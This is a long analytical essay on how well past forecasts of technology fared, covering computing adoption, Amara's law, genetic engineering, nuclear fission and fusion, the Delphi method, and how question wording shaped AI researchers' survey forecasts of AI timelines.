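From 2004 Elon and the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, replaced such casual remarks with something closer to a forecasting exercise. They asked large groups of experts whether they agreed with dated scenarios. One was that by 2014 the internet would expand people's social networks far beyond their traditional size, and that this would "enhance trust in society". The first half came true by most measures, since Facebook alone had more than a billion users by 2014. The second half did not, as about a third of Americans told the General Social Survey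 that most people can be trusted, no more than ten years earlier. Experts had to accept or reject the two halves together, which makes their answers hard to score. Elon adds that commentators of the early 1990s had mostly shared the hopeful view, although some worried about unequal access and commercialism.

About two-thirds of the experts agreed with another 2004 scenario, that a "devastating attack" would hit the information network or the country's power grid within ten years. By 2014 attackers had stolen a great deal of data and sabotaged individual targets, but no attack on the American network or grid had done damage that most people would call devastating. The agreement rate also can't be read as a probability, because every expert would have agreed if they all thought the attack 60% likely, just as they would if they all thought it nearly certain.

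### Feasibility, adoption and social effects

Forecasters of computing were best at judging what engineers could build. The fax machines and electronic banking that Kahn and Wiener forecast, Auerbach's bubble memory and Baer's four kinds of connection all appeared, often close to the expected date. Even the failed forecasts in the table described feasible technologies, and AT&T was already selling the Picturephone when it made its forecast. The steady improvement in chips helped forecasters, as Albright argued.

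The largest measured errors were in forecasts of adoption, and they ran in both directions, so no simple correction would have worked. A manager who divided every forecast by 100 after the Picturephone would have cut the forecast for American mobile phones, which was already too low, from 900,000 to 9,000. Carey and Elton conclude that most forecasts for new media were too high and a few were much too low, and they expected little improvement.

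Fewer forecasts of social effects are precise enough to grade, and those that are did badly. Caslon Analytics attributes to the US General Accounting Office a 1981 forecast that electronic mail would put two-thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000, but it does not identify the document, so the attribution is weak. The Postal Service employed more people in 2000 than in 1981. Getting such a forecast right requires predicting the technology, its adoption, and how people and institutions will respond. Wise found the same weakness in predictions from 1890 to 1940.

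The components of computing were predictable, but the products people would want were as hard to foresee as anything on Kahn and Wiener's list.

### Amara's law

Lin endorses the most popular generalisation about these errors, that people overrate a technology's short-run effects and underrate its long-run ones. It comes from Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, while Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says its date and context are unclear and that colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. Before Amara, J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist who helped start the research that led to the ARPANET, printed a similar "modern maxim" in 1965, about how much people could do in one year and in five or ten.

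Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives an economic explanation for both halves of the law. In the short run, engineers overlook ordinary obstacles, such as purchasing departments, existing equipment that a new product must work with, and staff who like their routines. In the long run, thousands of firms and users remove the obstacles, copy one another's successes and build things that nobody had planned. The MP3 format, for example, made music files small enough to send over the internet, but there were no licences or payment systems to go with it, which led to lawsuits and falling revenue around 2000. Streaming services later rebuilt the whole industry around the technology.

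Several cases fit the first half of the law. AT&T was too hopeful about the Picturephone, Negroponte was too hopeful about the number of internet users, and Eager was too hopeful about wireless data. Wireless data also fits the second half, since it became a far larger business than Eager described. Mobile phones do not fit the first half, because subscribers passed AT&T's 20-year forecast in under four years and EMCI's five-year forecast was also too low. Early computers do not fit it either, since IBM underestimated how many orders a single sales trip would bring for the 701. Satellite phones and Viewtron fit the first half but had no long run in which anyone could have underestimated them.

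Amara's law holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law looks stronger than it is because people tend to apply the second half only to technologies that succeeded. They say that the internet of 1999 was overrated and then underrated, but rarely consider failures such as bubble memory. The long-range forecasts that Mullins graded do not clearly support the law, since some of the predicted dates were too early and others too late.

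The law is also difficult to test because it does not define the short run or the long run, so anyone can place the boundary after seeing what happened. A proper test would need the same people to forecast a technology's effects at, say, five and 25 years, before anyone knew whether it would succeed. Elon's surveys asked about a single date, and companies such as AT&T rarely looked further ahead than an investment required.

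Video calls show how little Amara's law helps someone who has to make a decision. Four decades after AT&T launched its video telephone, Carey and Elton still classed the technology as a new medium that had not established itself. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hundreds of millions of people began using video calls for work, school and family. AT&T's engineers had been right that people would one day want to see each other on the telephone. A manager who accepted Amara's law in 1970 would have expected a delay, but could not have used the law to tell whether it would last five years or fifty.

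## Forecasts of genetic engineering and nuclear energy

Forecasters of computing could watch chips get steadily cheaper and faster. Genetic engineering and nuclear power also grew out of laboratory discoveries, but their progress depended on living bodies, on physics that nobody fully understood, and on what regulators and voters would accept. Some forecasts of these technologies were wrong by decades, while others came true on schedule.

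### The dangers that biologists feared in 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result inside bacteria. The first prominent forecasts about this technique, called recombinant DNA, were the biologists' own warnings. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a US Office of Technology Assessment report to Congress, describes what they feared. A monkey virus called SV40 could make human cells in a dish behave like cancer cells. If a researcher put its DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and accidentally swallowed some, an epidemic of cancer might follow.

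In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked biologists to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, under precautions matched to the estimated danger.

By 1980 most specialists thought an accidental catastrophe from genetic engineering highly unlikely. Experimenters had put polyoma, the most infectious tumour virus known in hamsters, into *E. coli*, and the bacteria caused no tumours in the test animals. A meeting of 45 experts had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* did not thrive in the human gut, and that adding genes known to make bacteria dangerous did not make the strain harmful.

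Another group calculated how much insulin a person would absorb if insulin-making bacteria escaped. They assumed that the bacteria replaced all the normal *E. coli* in the person's gut, devoted 30% of their protein production to insulin, and passed all of it into the blood. The person would absorb 0.6 units a day, compared with the 25 to 30 that a healthy body makes. The same method gave a less reassuring result for interferon, a protein that the body makes against viruses. The daily dose would be about the largest that doctors then used against cancer, and its long-term effects were unknown.

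The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported in 1981 that the Office thought the early fears were ill-founded but did not think the techniques were free of risk. Biologists have since run a vast number of these experiments, and nobody has shown that one caused an epidemic. If the warnings of 1975 were forecasts, they were too pessimistic about harm. But the scientists gave no probabilities, and their statement that "few, if any, believe that this methodology is free from risk" is compatible with a very small risk. They also took precautions because of the warnings, so we can't tell from the safe outcome what would have happened without those precautions.

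By contrast, forecasters underestimated the risk of deliberate harm. The organisers at Asilomar left weapons off the agenda. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment thought the practical problems of germ warfare would discourage anyone from using genetic engineering for it, and assumed that countries had signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons in good faith. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was secretly running a huge weapons programme, in which scientists engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

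### A timetable for more than 100 products

The 1981 report also contains an unusually detailed set of dated forecasts from Genex, a biotechnology company with an interest in the field's success. Eight of its scientists judged which commercial products engineered micro-organisms could make, and how soon. Genex then estimated that fermentation would produce a pound of chemical for 66 cents within five years and 24 cents within 20, and counted a product as worth making if its market price was about twice the cost. The timetable gives the years until large-scale production would be possible, not including time to build factories or get regulatory approval.

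| Product | Forecast in 1981 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human insulin | 5 years | US approval in 1982 |
| Human growth hormone | 5 years | US approval in 1985 |
| Interferon | 5 years | US approval in 1986 |
| Hepatitis vaccine | 5 years | US approval in 1986, for hepatitis B |
| Rennin, an enzyme for making cheese | 5 years | US approval in 1990 |
| Growth hormone for cattle | 5 years | US approval in 1993 |
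| Epstein-Barr virus vaccine | 5 years | None yet |
| Common cold vaccine | 15 years | None yet |
| Ammonia | 15 years | Factories still make it mainly from natural gas and coal |
| Gene treatment for sickle-cell anaemia | 15 years | First approval in 2023 |
| Gene treatment for thalassaemia | 20 years | First approval in 2019 |
| Gene treatment for haemophilia | 20 years | First approval in 2022 |

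The table covers 12 of more than 100 products, so it does not give an overall hit rate. The forecasts were good for human insulin and human growth hormone, and if anything the forecast dates were slightly too late. Researchers had already made both in bacteria by 1979, so only production and testing remained. Regulation and controversy largely caused the delay to cattle growth hormone.

The Office of Technology Assessment was too cautious about adoption of the medical proteins. It suggested that human insulin might become "a kind of insurance" in case animal insulin ran short. Eli Lilly, which was about to sell human insulin, projected shortages in the 1990s, while Novo, which sold animal insulin, expected demand in 1996 to use only 40% of the potential supply. Doctors switched to human insulin anyway, and Lilly eventually stopped selling animal insulin in the United States.

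Engineered growth hormone and blood-clotting proteins also spread faster than a comparison of supplies would have suggested. The agency that collected growth hormone from human corpses thought it could meet demand. But in 1985 doctors learned that some of that hormone had given patients a fatal brain disease, and the engineered version became the only safe choice. According to the report, donated blood would also supply more than enough clotting protein for people with haemophilia. Two months after the report was published, doctors described the first cases of AIDS, which later spread to thousands of people through those blood products.

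Genex expected five groups of products, including hormones and gene preparations, to be worth about $5 billion a year within 20 years, or about $11 billion in 2001 money. Erythropoietin, a hormone that treats anaemia, alone earned more than $5 billion in 2001. Genex had left it out of its timetable, although the main report had mentioned it as a research target. The editors of *Technology Review* also missed one of the most successful products.

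The Office handled interferon better, declining to give a single sales figure. It forecast sales of tens of billions of dollars if the drug worked broadly against viruses and cancer, but far less if it worked against only one or two viruses. Interferon turned out to help with hepatitis, multiple sclerosis and a few cancers, and its sales fell between the two forecasts.

Forecasts for vaccines and bulk chemicals fared much worse than those for medical proteins. The report said that companies would probably be selling an engineered vaccine for foot-and-mouth disease outside the United States by 1985. The plan was to have bacteria make one protein from the virus's shell. The bacteria could make it, but the protein alone did not provoke a strong enough immune response to protect animals well, so the forecast was wrong about feasibility. Farmers still rely mainly on vaccines made from killed virus.

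For bulk chemicals, the forecast was wrong mainly about cost. Genex wrote that within 20 years engineered microbes could make everything on its list, including aniline, phenol and other chemicals that come from oil, more cheaply than conventional methods. It called its assumptions about fermentation "extremely conservative", but it compared fermentation with the prices of 1979 and 1980, when oil was expensive. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and in 2001 the industry still made nearly all of these chemicals by conventional methods.

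The Office of Technology Assessment rightly doubted that cloning or gene transfer in farm animals would affect American production before 2000. US regulators first approved an engineered animal for food, a salmon, in 2015. The Office gave no firm date for crops, though it noted that breeders could seldom grow a whole maize or wheat plant from a single altered cell. In a later study of farming, it expected many new technologies, including biotechnology, to be available in the 1990s. Engineered soybeans and maize went on sale in 1996, and by 2000 engineered soybeans covered more than half of the American soybean area. The technology stalled in Europe, where governments stopped approving new engineered crops for several years over the same period.

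### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells. Doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began the first approved trial in 1990, on a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency. By the end of 1995 researchers had won approval for more than 100 trials, but a panel set up by the NIH found no clear proof that any had worked, and criticised the overselling of results. But W. French Anderson, who led the 1990 trial, wrote in *Nature* in 1998 that gene therapy would almost certainly revolutionise medicine within 25 years.

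The next year an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial. Starting in 2000, doctors in Paris cured several children of a severe immune deficiency, but the treatment gave some of them leukaemia. China approved a gene therapy in 2003, the European Union in 2012 and the United States in 2017. By Anderson's deadline in 2023, doctors could use gene therapy to treat some blood cancers and a number of rare inherited diseases, often at a cost of more than $1 million per patient. These treatments are a major advance, but they have not changed medicine for most patients.

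The forecasts were wrong mainly about timing, and regulators caused only part of that error. Genex's dates implied treatments for sickle-cell anaemia by 1996 and for thalassaemia and haemophilia by 2001. The first trial patients to show lasting benefit were treated in about 2014 for sickle-cell anaemia, 2007 for thalassaemia and 2010 for haemophilia. Researchers knew which gene was faulty in each disease, but they needed years to find a safe way of getting a working copy into enough cells. Price was also an obstacle, which few people expected in 1981. One company withdrew its thalassaemia treatment from Europe in 2021 after failing to agree on prices with governments.

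### The Human Genome Project and a bet on its result

The planners of the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all the DNA in a human cell, expected it to take 15 years from 1990 and cost about $3 billion. It ended in April 2003, two years early, and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The planners had expected sequencing to become much cheaper, so they left most of it for the final years. Competition from a private company, Celera, also hurried them after 1998. Their forecast of timing and cost was remarkably good for a project without precedent in biology, although the sequence they declared finished still lacked about 8% of the genome, which other researchers filled in by 2022.

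The scientists did much worse at predicting what they would find. At a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 2000, they started GeneSweep, a betting pool on the number of human genes. Progress Educational Trust's *Scientists place bets on human genes* reports that a bet cost $1 at first, and that early guesses ran from 27,462 to 153,478, much like the published estimates. By 2003 a bet cost $20. UCT News' *Gene fever sweeping the world* (2003) reports that 165 bets averaged 61,170 and that only protein-coding genes counted.

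The answer, from a database the organisers had chosen in advance, was 24,847 genes. According to the podcast Genetics Unzipped, about 460 people had placed bets, which averaged around 60,000 and were all too high. Lee Rowen, a genome researcher in Seattle, won with a bet of 25,947. Only two other people had bet on fewer than 30,000 genes. One of them, Olivier Jaillon, had worked on a study that compared human DNA with that of a pufferfish and estimated 28,000 to 34,000 genes.

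A biochemist argued on the blog Sandwalk (2007) that people exaggerate how wrong the experts were about the number of genes, because many guessed between 40,000 and 50,000. This fairly corrects accounts in which everyone expected 100,000, but the lower guesses were still 60–100% too high.

Nearly all of the bettors would have done better by guessing that humans had as many genes as a roundworm. When the pool opened, scientists had sequenced the full genomes of two animals, and Foresight Institute's *Gene scientists bet on size of human genome* gives their totals as 19,099 genes for a roundworm and 13,601 for a fruit fly. The worm's total was 23% below the 2003 human count and is closer still to the modern count of about 20,000. Most bettors assumed that a more complicated animal must need many more genes, and because they shared that assumption, averaging hundreds of guesses did not cancel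 the error. GeneSweep asked about an existing fact rather than feasibility, timing or adoption, but it shows how much specialists could still misjudge about the system they hoped to engineer.

### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was thinking of experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Nearly all the protons missed the nuclei, so the equipment used far more energy than the reactions released.

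Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. The recently discovered neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the number of reactions would double at every step. Eighty doublings give about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, but he did not know which element would work and spent years on the wrong ones. German chemists split uranium in December 1938, and in December 1942 a team in Chicago that included Szilard ran the first chain reaction in a reactor.

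Rutherford was wrong about feasibility, and this became obvious nine years later. He described the methods of 1933 correctly but, like Hartree on computers, did not allow for new ones. Szilard was right about the principle but gave no date or probability, so his expectation is hard to score.

The novelist H. G. Wells had been more exact. In *The World Set Free* (1914), which Szilard had read, scientists learn to release atomic energy in 1933 and industry adopts atomic engines in 1953. A reactor first generated electricity in 1951. But people remember the novel because it came so close.

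### How many reactors there would be in 2000

By the 1960s nobody doubted that reactors worked, and governments were forecasting how many there would be. A 1967 forecast quoted by Muehlhauser had "installed power" in the European Economic Community growing a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. This can only mean nuclear power, because the six member countries already had far more than 3,700 megawatts of other power stations. Official forecasts from the early 1970s were further from the truth:

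| Forecast for 2000 | Made in | Expected capacity (gigawatts) | Actual (gigawatts) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six countries of the European Economic Community | 1967 | 370 | About 90 | 4 times too high |
| United States, by its Atomic Energy Commission | Early 1970s | More than 1,000 | About 98 | More than 10 times too high |
| World, by the International Atomic Energy Agency | 1974 | 3,600–5,000 | About 350 | 10–14 times too high |

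The forecasters had assumed that American electricity use would keep growing by about 7% a year. At that rate it would have multiplied sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. Reactors also cost more than planned. A government review of 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 found that they had cost about three times the original estimates. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned the public further against nuclear power.

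The nuclear forecasts were wrong about cost and adoption. France, where a single state-owned company built reactors to a few standard designs, was getting about three quarters of its electricity from them by 2000, so the technology could work on that scale.

In 1975 a US government study estimated that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in each year of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores. Excluding Chernobyl, whose Soviet design the study did not cover, there were two accidents, while the estimate implied about one. That suggests the estimate was too low, but two accidents are too few to prove it.

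### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to achieve controlled release of fusion energy within two decades. No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls from 60 years of briefings that the predicted wait for a fusion reactor grew as the research aged. It was 10 years when the research was 10 years old and 20 years when the research was 20 years old. People in the field joke instead that the wait is always 30 years.

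In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. They fitted a curve to 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 about when fusion would arrive. The typical predicted wait for a first plant supplying electricity was 19.3 years in 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. They conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

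Turning the waits into dates gives a clearer picture:

| Year of statement | Typical wait (years) | Implied date of first plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

The expected date slipped by almost 30 years between 1993 and 2013 and then held steady. If it continues to hold, that will be the first sign in the series that forecasters have a realistic date.

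The data are weak, however. About a dozen of the 45 statements are versions of the joke, such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy", which Takeda and colleagues counted as an estimate of 50 years. A straight line fitted to the estimates shows no statistically significant change over the four decades. Takeda also works for a fusion start-up, as Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away* notes.

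Some of the fusion forecasts can now be checked. A 1989 statement that fusion was 10 or 20 years away was wrong, and the 2025 target for a demonstration plant given in a 2005 account was missed. A more careful group in 1989 forecast large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest and probably not before 2030, and nothing has contradicted that.

Defenders of fusion say the forecast dates depended on funding. In 1976 American planners projected a demonstration plant by 1990 under the largest of several budgets, and none at all if spending stayed level. Congress spent less than the level budget for most of the following decades, so the planners' dates were never properly tested. In IAEA's *Fusion ready when society needs it*, Melanie Windridge of the Fusion Industry Association says the joke that fusion is always decades away ignores scientific progress.

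A lack of funding does not explain every delay in fusion. Governments funded ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, but its start has slipped from 2016 to the 2030s and its cost has multiplied. The National Ignition Facility in California aimed by 2012 to get more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers put in, but did not succeed until December 2022.

### Do biology and energy share a direction of error?

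It is tempting to conclude that forecasters of biology and energy promise too much, too soon. The cases do not divide that neatly:

| Forecast | Too optimistic about | Too pessimistic about |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Deliberate misuse | Accidents |
| Medical proteins, 1981 | | Adoption |
| Foot-and-mouth vaccine, 1981 | Feasibility | |
| Bulk chemicals, 1981 | Cost | |
| Gene therapy, 1981 and 1998 | Timing, cost | |
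| Human Genome Project, 1990 | | Timing, cost |
| Fission, 1933 | | Feasibility |
| Reactors in 2000 | Cost, adoption | |
| Fusion power, from 1955 | Timing | |

The large timing errors were optimistic: gene therapy and fusion were decades late, while the genome was only two years early. This is probably because gene therapy and fusion needed solutions that nobody had found, whereas insulin and the genome needed only improvements to methods that already worked. Computing forecasts depended on fewer unsolved problems, except for those that predicted "high-IQ machines".

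Forecasts look too early partly because of which cases are included. If something still hasn't happened, every forecast date that has passed was too early, so a list that includes unsolved problems such as fusion and the common cold will always make forecasters look too optimistic. The famous cases are also not a representative sample, and the larger set of forecasts that Mullins graded showed no overall tendency to be early or late.

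Wind and solar power are the strongest evidence against a rule that energy forecasts are too hopeful, because experts expected their costs to fall more slowly than they did. Factories make solar panels by the million and improve them with each batch, while builders assemble a large reactor on site over many years. DNA sequencing resembled solar panels, since laboratories repeated the same step billions of times and each repetition became cheaper. Forecasters may therefore have been too cautious about products that engineers can make and test quickly in large numbers, such as computer chips, and too hopeful about those they cannot.

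This explanation fits the cases, but it is easy to find one that fits once the results are known. Fusion may soon provide a fairer test. Several private companies are developing machines much smaller than ITER, hoping to build and improve them faster, and three out of four fusion companies surveyed in 2022 expected to generate power in the 2030s.

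## Which ways of asking did better

A physicist who says that fusion is 20 years away may mean the most likely date, the earliest possible date or the date by which it is almost certain. Forecasts depend partly on the elicitation format, or how the question is asked. Researchers have tried questioning experts in several rounds, asking for probabilities instead of dates, asking for ranges, and asking for similar past cases before the forecast.

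Researchers can compare question formats by waiting to see which produced answers closer to what happened, or by giving randomly chosen halves of a group different versions of a question and comparing their answers right away. If the halves disagree because of the wording, at least one version is misleading, but only the outcome can show which. Most of the evidence on unprecedented technologies comes from the second method.

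### The Delphi method in 1964

RAND designed the Delphi method to get more out of a group of experts than a meeting would. In a meeting, people may give in to a persuasive speaker, follow the majority, or defend an opinion because they have already stated it publicly. Delphi's anonymous questionnaires remove most of that pressure. Olaf Helmer, who co-invented the method, hoped planners would give up "haphazard intuitive gambles" (*Analysis of the Future*, 1967).

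Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe the best-known early use of the method. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and 14 or 15 people replied on average. The panel on scientific breakthroughs worked like this:

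1. Members listed inventions and discoveries that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer merged the answers into 49 items.
2. For each item, members divided their probability among several periods, ending with "later than 2013". Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave the item an even chance, then took the median and the quartiles, the two dates that enclose the middle half of the answers.
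3. Gordon and Helmer announced that the panel broadly agreed on ten items and invited strong dissenters to explain themselves. They picked 17 of the other 39 for more work, reworded some, and asked for new dates. Members whose dates were unusually early or late had to give reasons.
4. They repeated the process with the items that were still in dispute.

The report follows three items through these rounds. The dates in brackets are the quartiles.

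| Item | Median date, round 2 | Median date, round 3 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | Doctors in Paris began curing children with gene therapy in 2000, and Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012 |
| Popular use of drugs that control personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | Millions of people already took tranquillisers in 1964, and Prozac went on sale in the United States in 1988 |
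| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 (1972–1988) | Agreed, so no new date | Five-day forecasts are now about as good as one-day forecasts were in 1980 |

None of the three has a clear result. A lenient grader could mark all of them correct, but a strict one could object that the drugs arrived before the forecast and that weather forecasts still aren't reliable.

The experts' dates moved closer together between rounds. The middle half of the dates for controlling heredity spanned 51 years in the second round and 26 in the third. For personality drugs, the span fell from 66 years to 53. But the panel's membership changed between rounds, and Gordon and Helmer reworded both items. They guessed that clearer wording had narrowed the ranges, and were even less sure why the medians had moved. A group can also converge on a wrong date. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable,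 and argued only that planners would otherwise rely on guesses that nobody had examined.

### How accurate Delphi forecasts have been

Mullins counted 11 successes (18%) among the 61 forecasts from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study that the team could check. The table prints 16.4% beside this count, but that is the success rate for the 61 forecasts from expert opinion, ten of which succeeded. The two sets overlap almost completely, except that the first includes a success that came from a scenario and the second includes a failed forecast from another document.

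The grading may have been harsher than it looks. Mullins counted a forecast with a range as successful only if the event fell inside the range. Muehlhauser quotes the weather forecast as "between 1972 and 1988", but those years are the panel's quartiles, so half of the panel's even-chance dates lay outside them. If the team took the other ranges from the quartiles too, even a panel whose disagreements perfectly matched the real uncertainty would have scored only about 50%.

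Vague wording explains less of the failure than the three examples suggest. Mullins's graders needed at least moderate interpretation for 46% of the study's forecasts, compared with 41% across all the documents.

Other Delphi surveys did better, or appeared to. In 2011, Parente and Anderson-Parente graded 18 scenarios for mental health care from a 1981 Delphi survey and found that 13 had turned out as forecast. The forecasters had only to judge whether each would happen within 30 years, not when. Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys since 1970–71, when the first covered 644 topics up to 2000. A review described by Rantanen found that about a quarter of those topics had come true by 1996, or roughly two-thirds counting those only partly realised.

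These hit rates, from 18% to 72%, don't show whether the Delphi method's extra rounds helped, because none of the surveys also had similar experts answer the same questions in an ordinary meeting or a single round.

Laboratory experiments have compared the Delphi method, which uses anonymous feedback, with other ways of combining people's estimates. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes experiments that RAND ran in 1968, mostly with university students and questions whose answers could be found in an almanac. Face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made them more accurate. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the experiments published since. Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two.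 They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other structured ways of running a group.

This is good evidence that experts should write down their answers before they talk. Mullins cites a similar finding by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that joint forecasts agreed on by experts are markedly less accurate than the average of separate forecasts. But the experiments mostly asked about facts or near-term events. Feedback can improve a group's answer if members who know the answer keep it and those who know least move furthest towards the others. Where nobody knows the answer, as with a technology 40 years away, the same feedback may make people agree without making them more accurate.

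Results for one version of the Delphi method may not apply to another. Organisations in the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan went on to publish hundreds of Delphi studies, according to a critical review by RAND. *Delphi Critique* notes that the many variants have no agreed definition and that some differ widely from RAND's procedure.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

Gordon and Helmer also asked their war panel how likely another major war was. The median answers were 10% within 10 years and 25% within 25 years. Gordon and Helmer could instead have asked by what years the chance would reach 10% and 25%. Someone with settled views would answer both kinds of question consistently, but AI researchers do not.

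AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, or about 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation did not mention risk and that test respondents talked through the questions aloud so the group could find confusing wording. Nearly everyone who saw a question answered it.

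*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked researchers about milestones in two ways. Half of them, chosen at random, were given fixed probabilities and said in how many years the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the chance that the milestone would arrive within each. Each person saw only one version, so the difference between the two comes from different people, not from the same people contradicting themselves.

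The largest question was about high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues define as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date with a 50% chance was 17 years away when the question fixed the probabilities and 34 years away when it fixed the years. This 17-year difference from wording is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The two earlier surveys had also produced later dates when they fixed the years.

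Grace and colleagues do not know which wording is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which produced the usually quoted figure of a 50% chance by 2047. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging need judgment. For example, a researcher asked about fixed years might give 20% for 10 years, 35% for 20 and 65% for 50. The researcher never names the date with a 50% chance, so the analyst has to read it off the curve.

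The years listed on the form may influence the answer. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that 50 is a reasonable horizon and reserve some probability for it. This is a guess, because the survey did not test other sets of years.

Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has since advanced faster than most experts expected. This makes the earlier dates look better, but it is weak evidence for the fixed-probability format, because a format that makes every forecast date earlier will do well on a technology that arrives early and badly on one that takes longer than expected, like fusion.

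### All tasks or all occupations

The survey contains a larger gap. Grace and colleagues also asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, the researchers told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it.

| Question | 10% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2022 survey |
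|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the forecast dates for the two should be close. They were 69 years apart in the 2023 survey and more than 60 years apart in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Different people again answered the two questions. If the questions mean the same thing, at least one set of dates must be badly wrong, and we can tell this before 2116.

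Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Before answering about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about that job may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Some may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or counted the time employers would take to adopt the machines. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

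Wording mattered less when AI Impacts asked in 2023 about human extinction or a similar disaster from advanced AI. It put the question in several slightly different ways, and the median answer was 5% or 10% each time. These stable answers may not reflect firm beliefs, because people may choose 5% as the usual way to say "unlikely but possible".

Comparing surveys from different years is safer than trusting a forecast date from any one of them. AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical, so changes in the answers are unlikely to come from new wording. The 2023 figures still dominated discussion in April 2026, when Sarma and colleagues called that survey the most recent large one, although AI Impacts had surveyed researchers again in 2024.

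### Asking for a range

A range lets forecasters admit what they do not know, and lets others check whether they admit enough of it.

In November 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, published *You should forecast the future of AI*, a questionnaire with 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. Many asked for a 90% range. Carlini (2025) examined the answers long before anyone could grade them. One question asked what share of participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them can be right, whatever happens, even though anyone could have guaranteed a correct range by answering "between 0% and 100%".

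This argument doesn't depend on knowing the outcomes. If the readers' ranges were calibrated, about 90% of them would contain the answer on average across the questions, so most questions would have some value inside nearly everyone's range. A single question can't prove overconfidence, because a calibrated group will still sometimes be wrong together. Carlini's stronger evidence is that the same pattern appeared throughout, though Carlini thought readers were better calibrated on some questions, such as whether transformers, the design behind today's language models, would still dominate.

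Some of the narrow ranges were hard to defend even at the time. A few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while another gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion. Some gave the programming question an upper limit below 50%, although Carlini thought an existing model could probably already beat half of the contestants. The format also restricted readers, since one question capped answers at $3 trillion and many went up to that cap for 2030.

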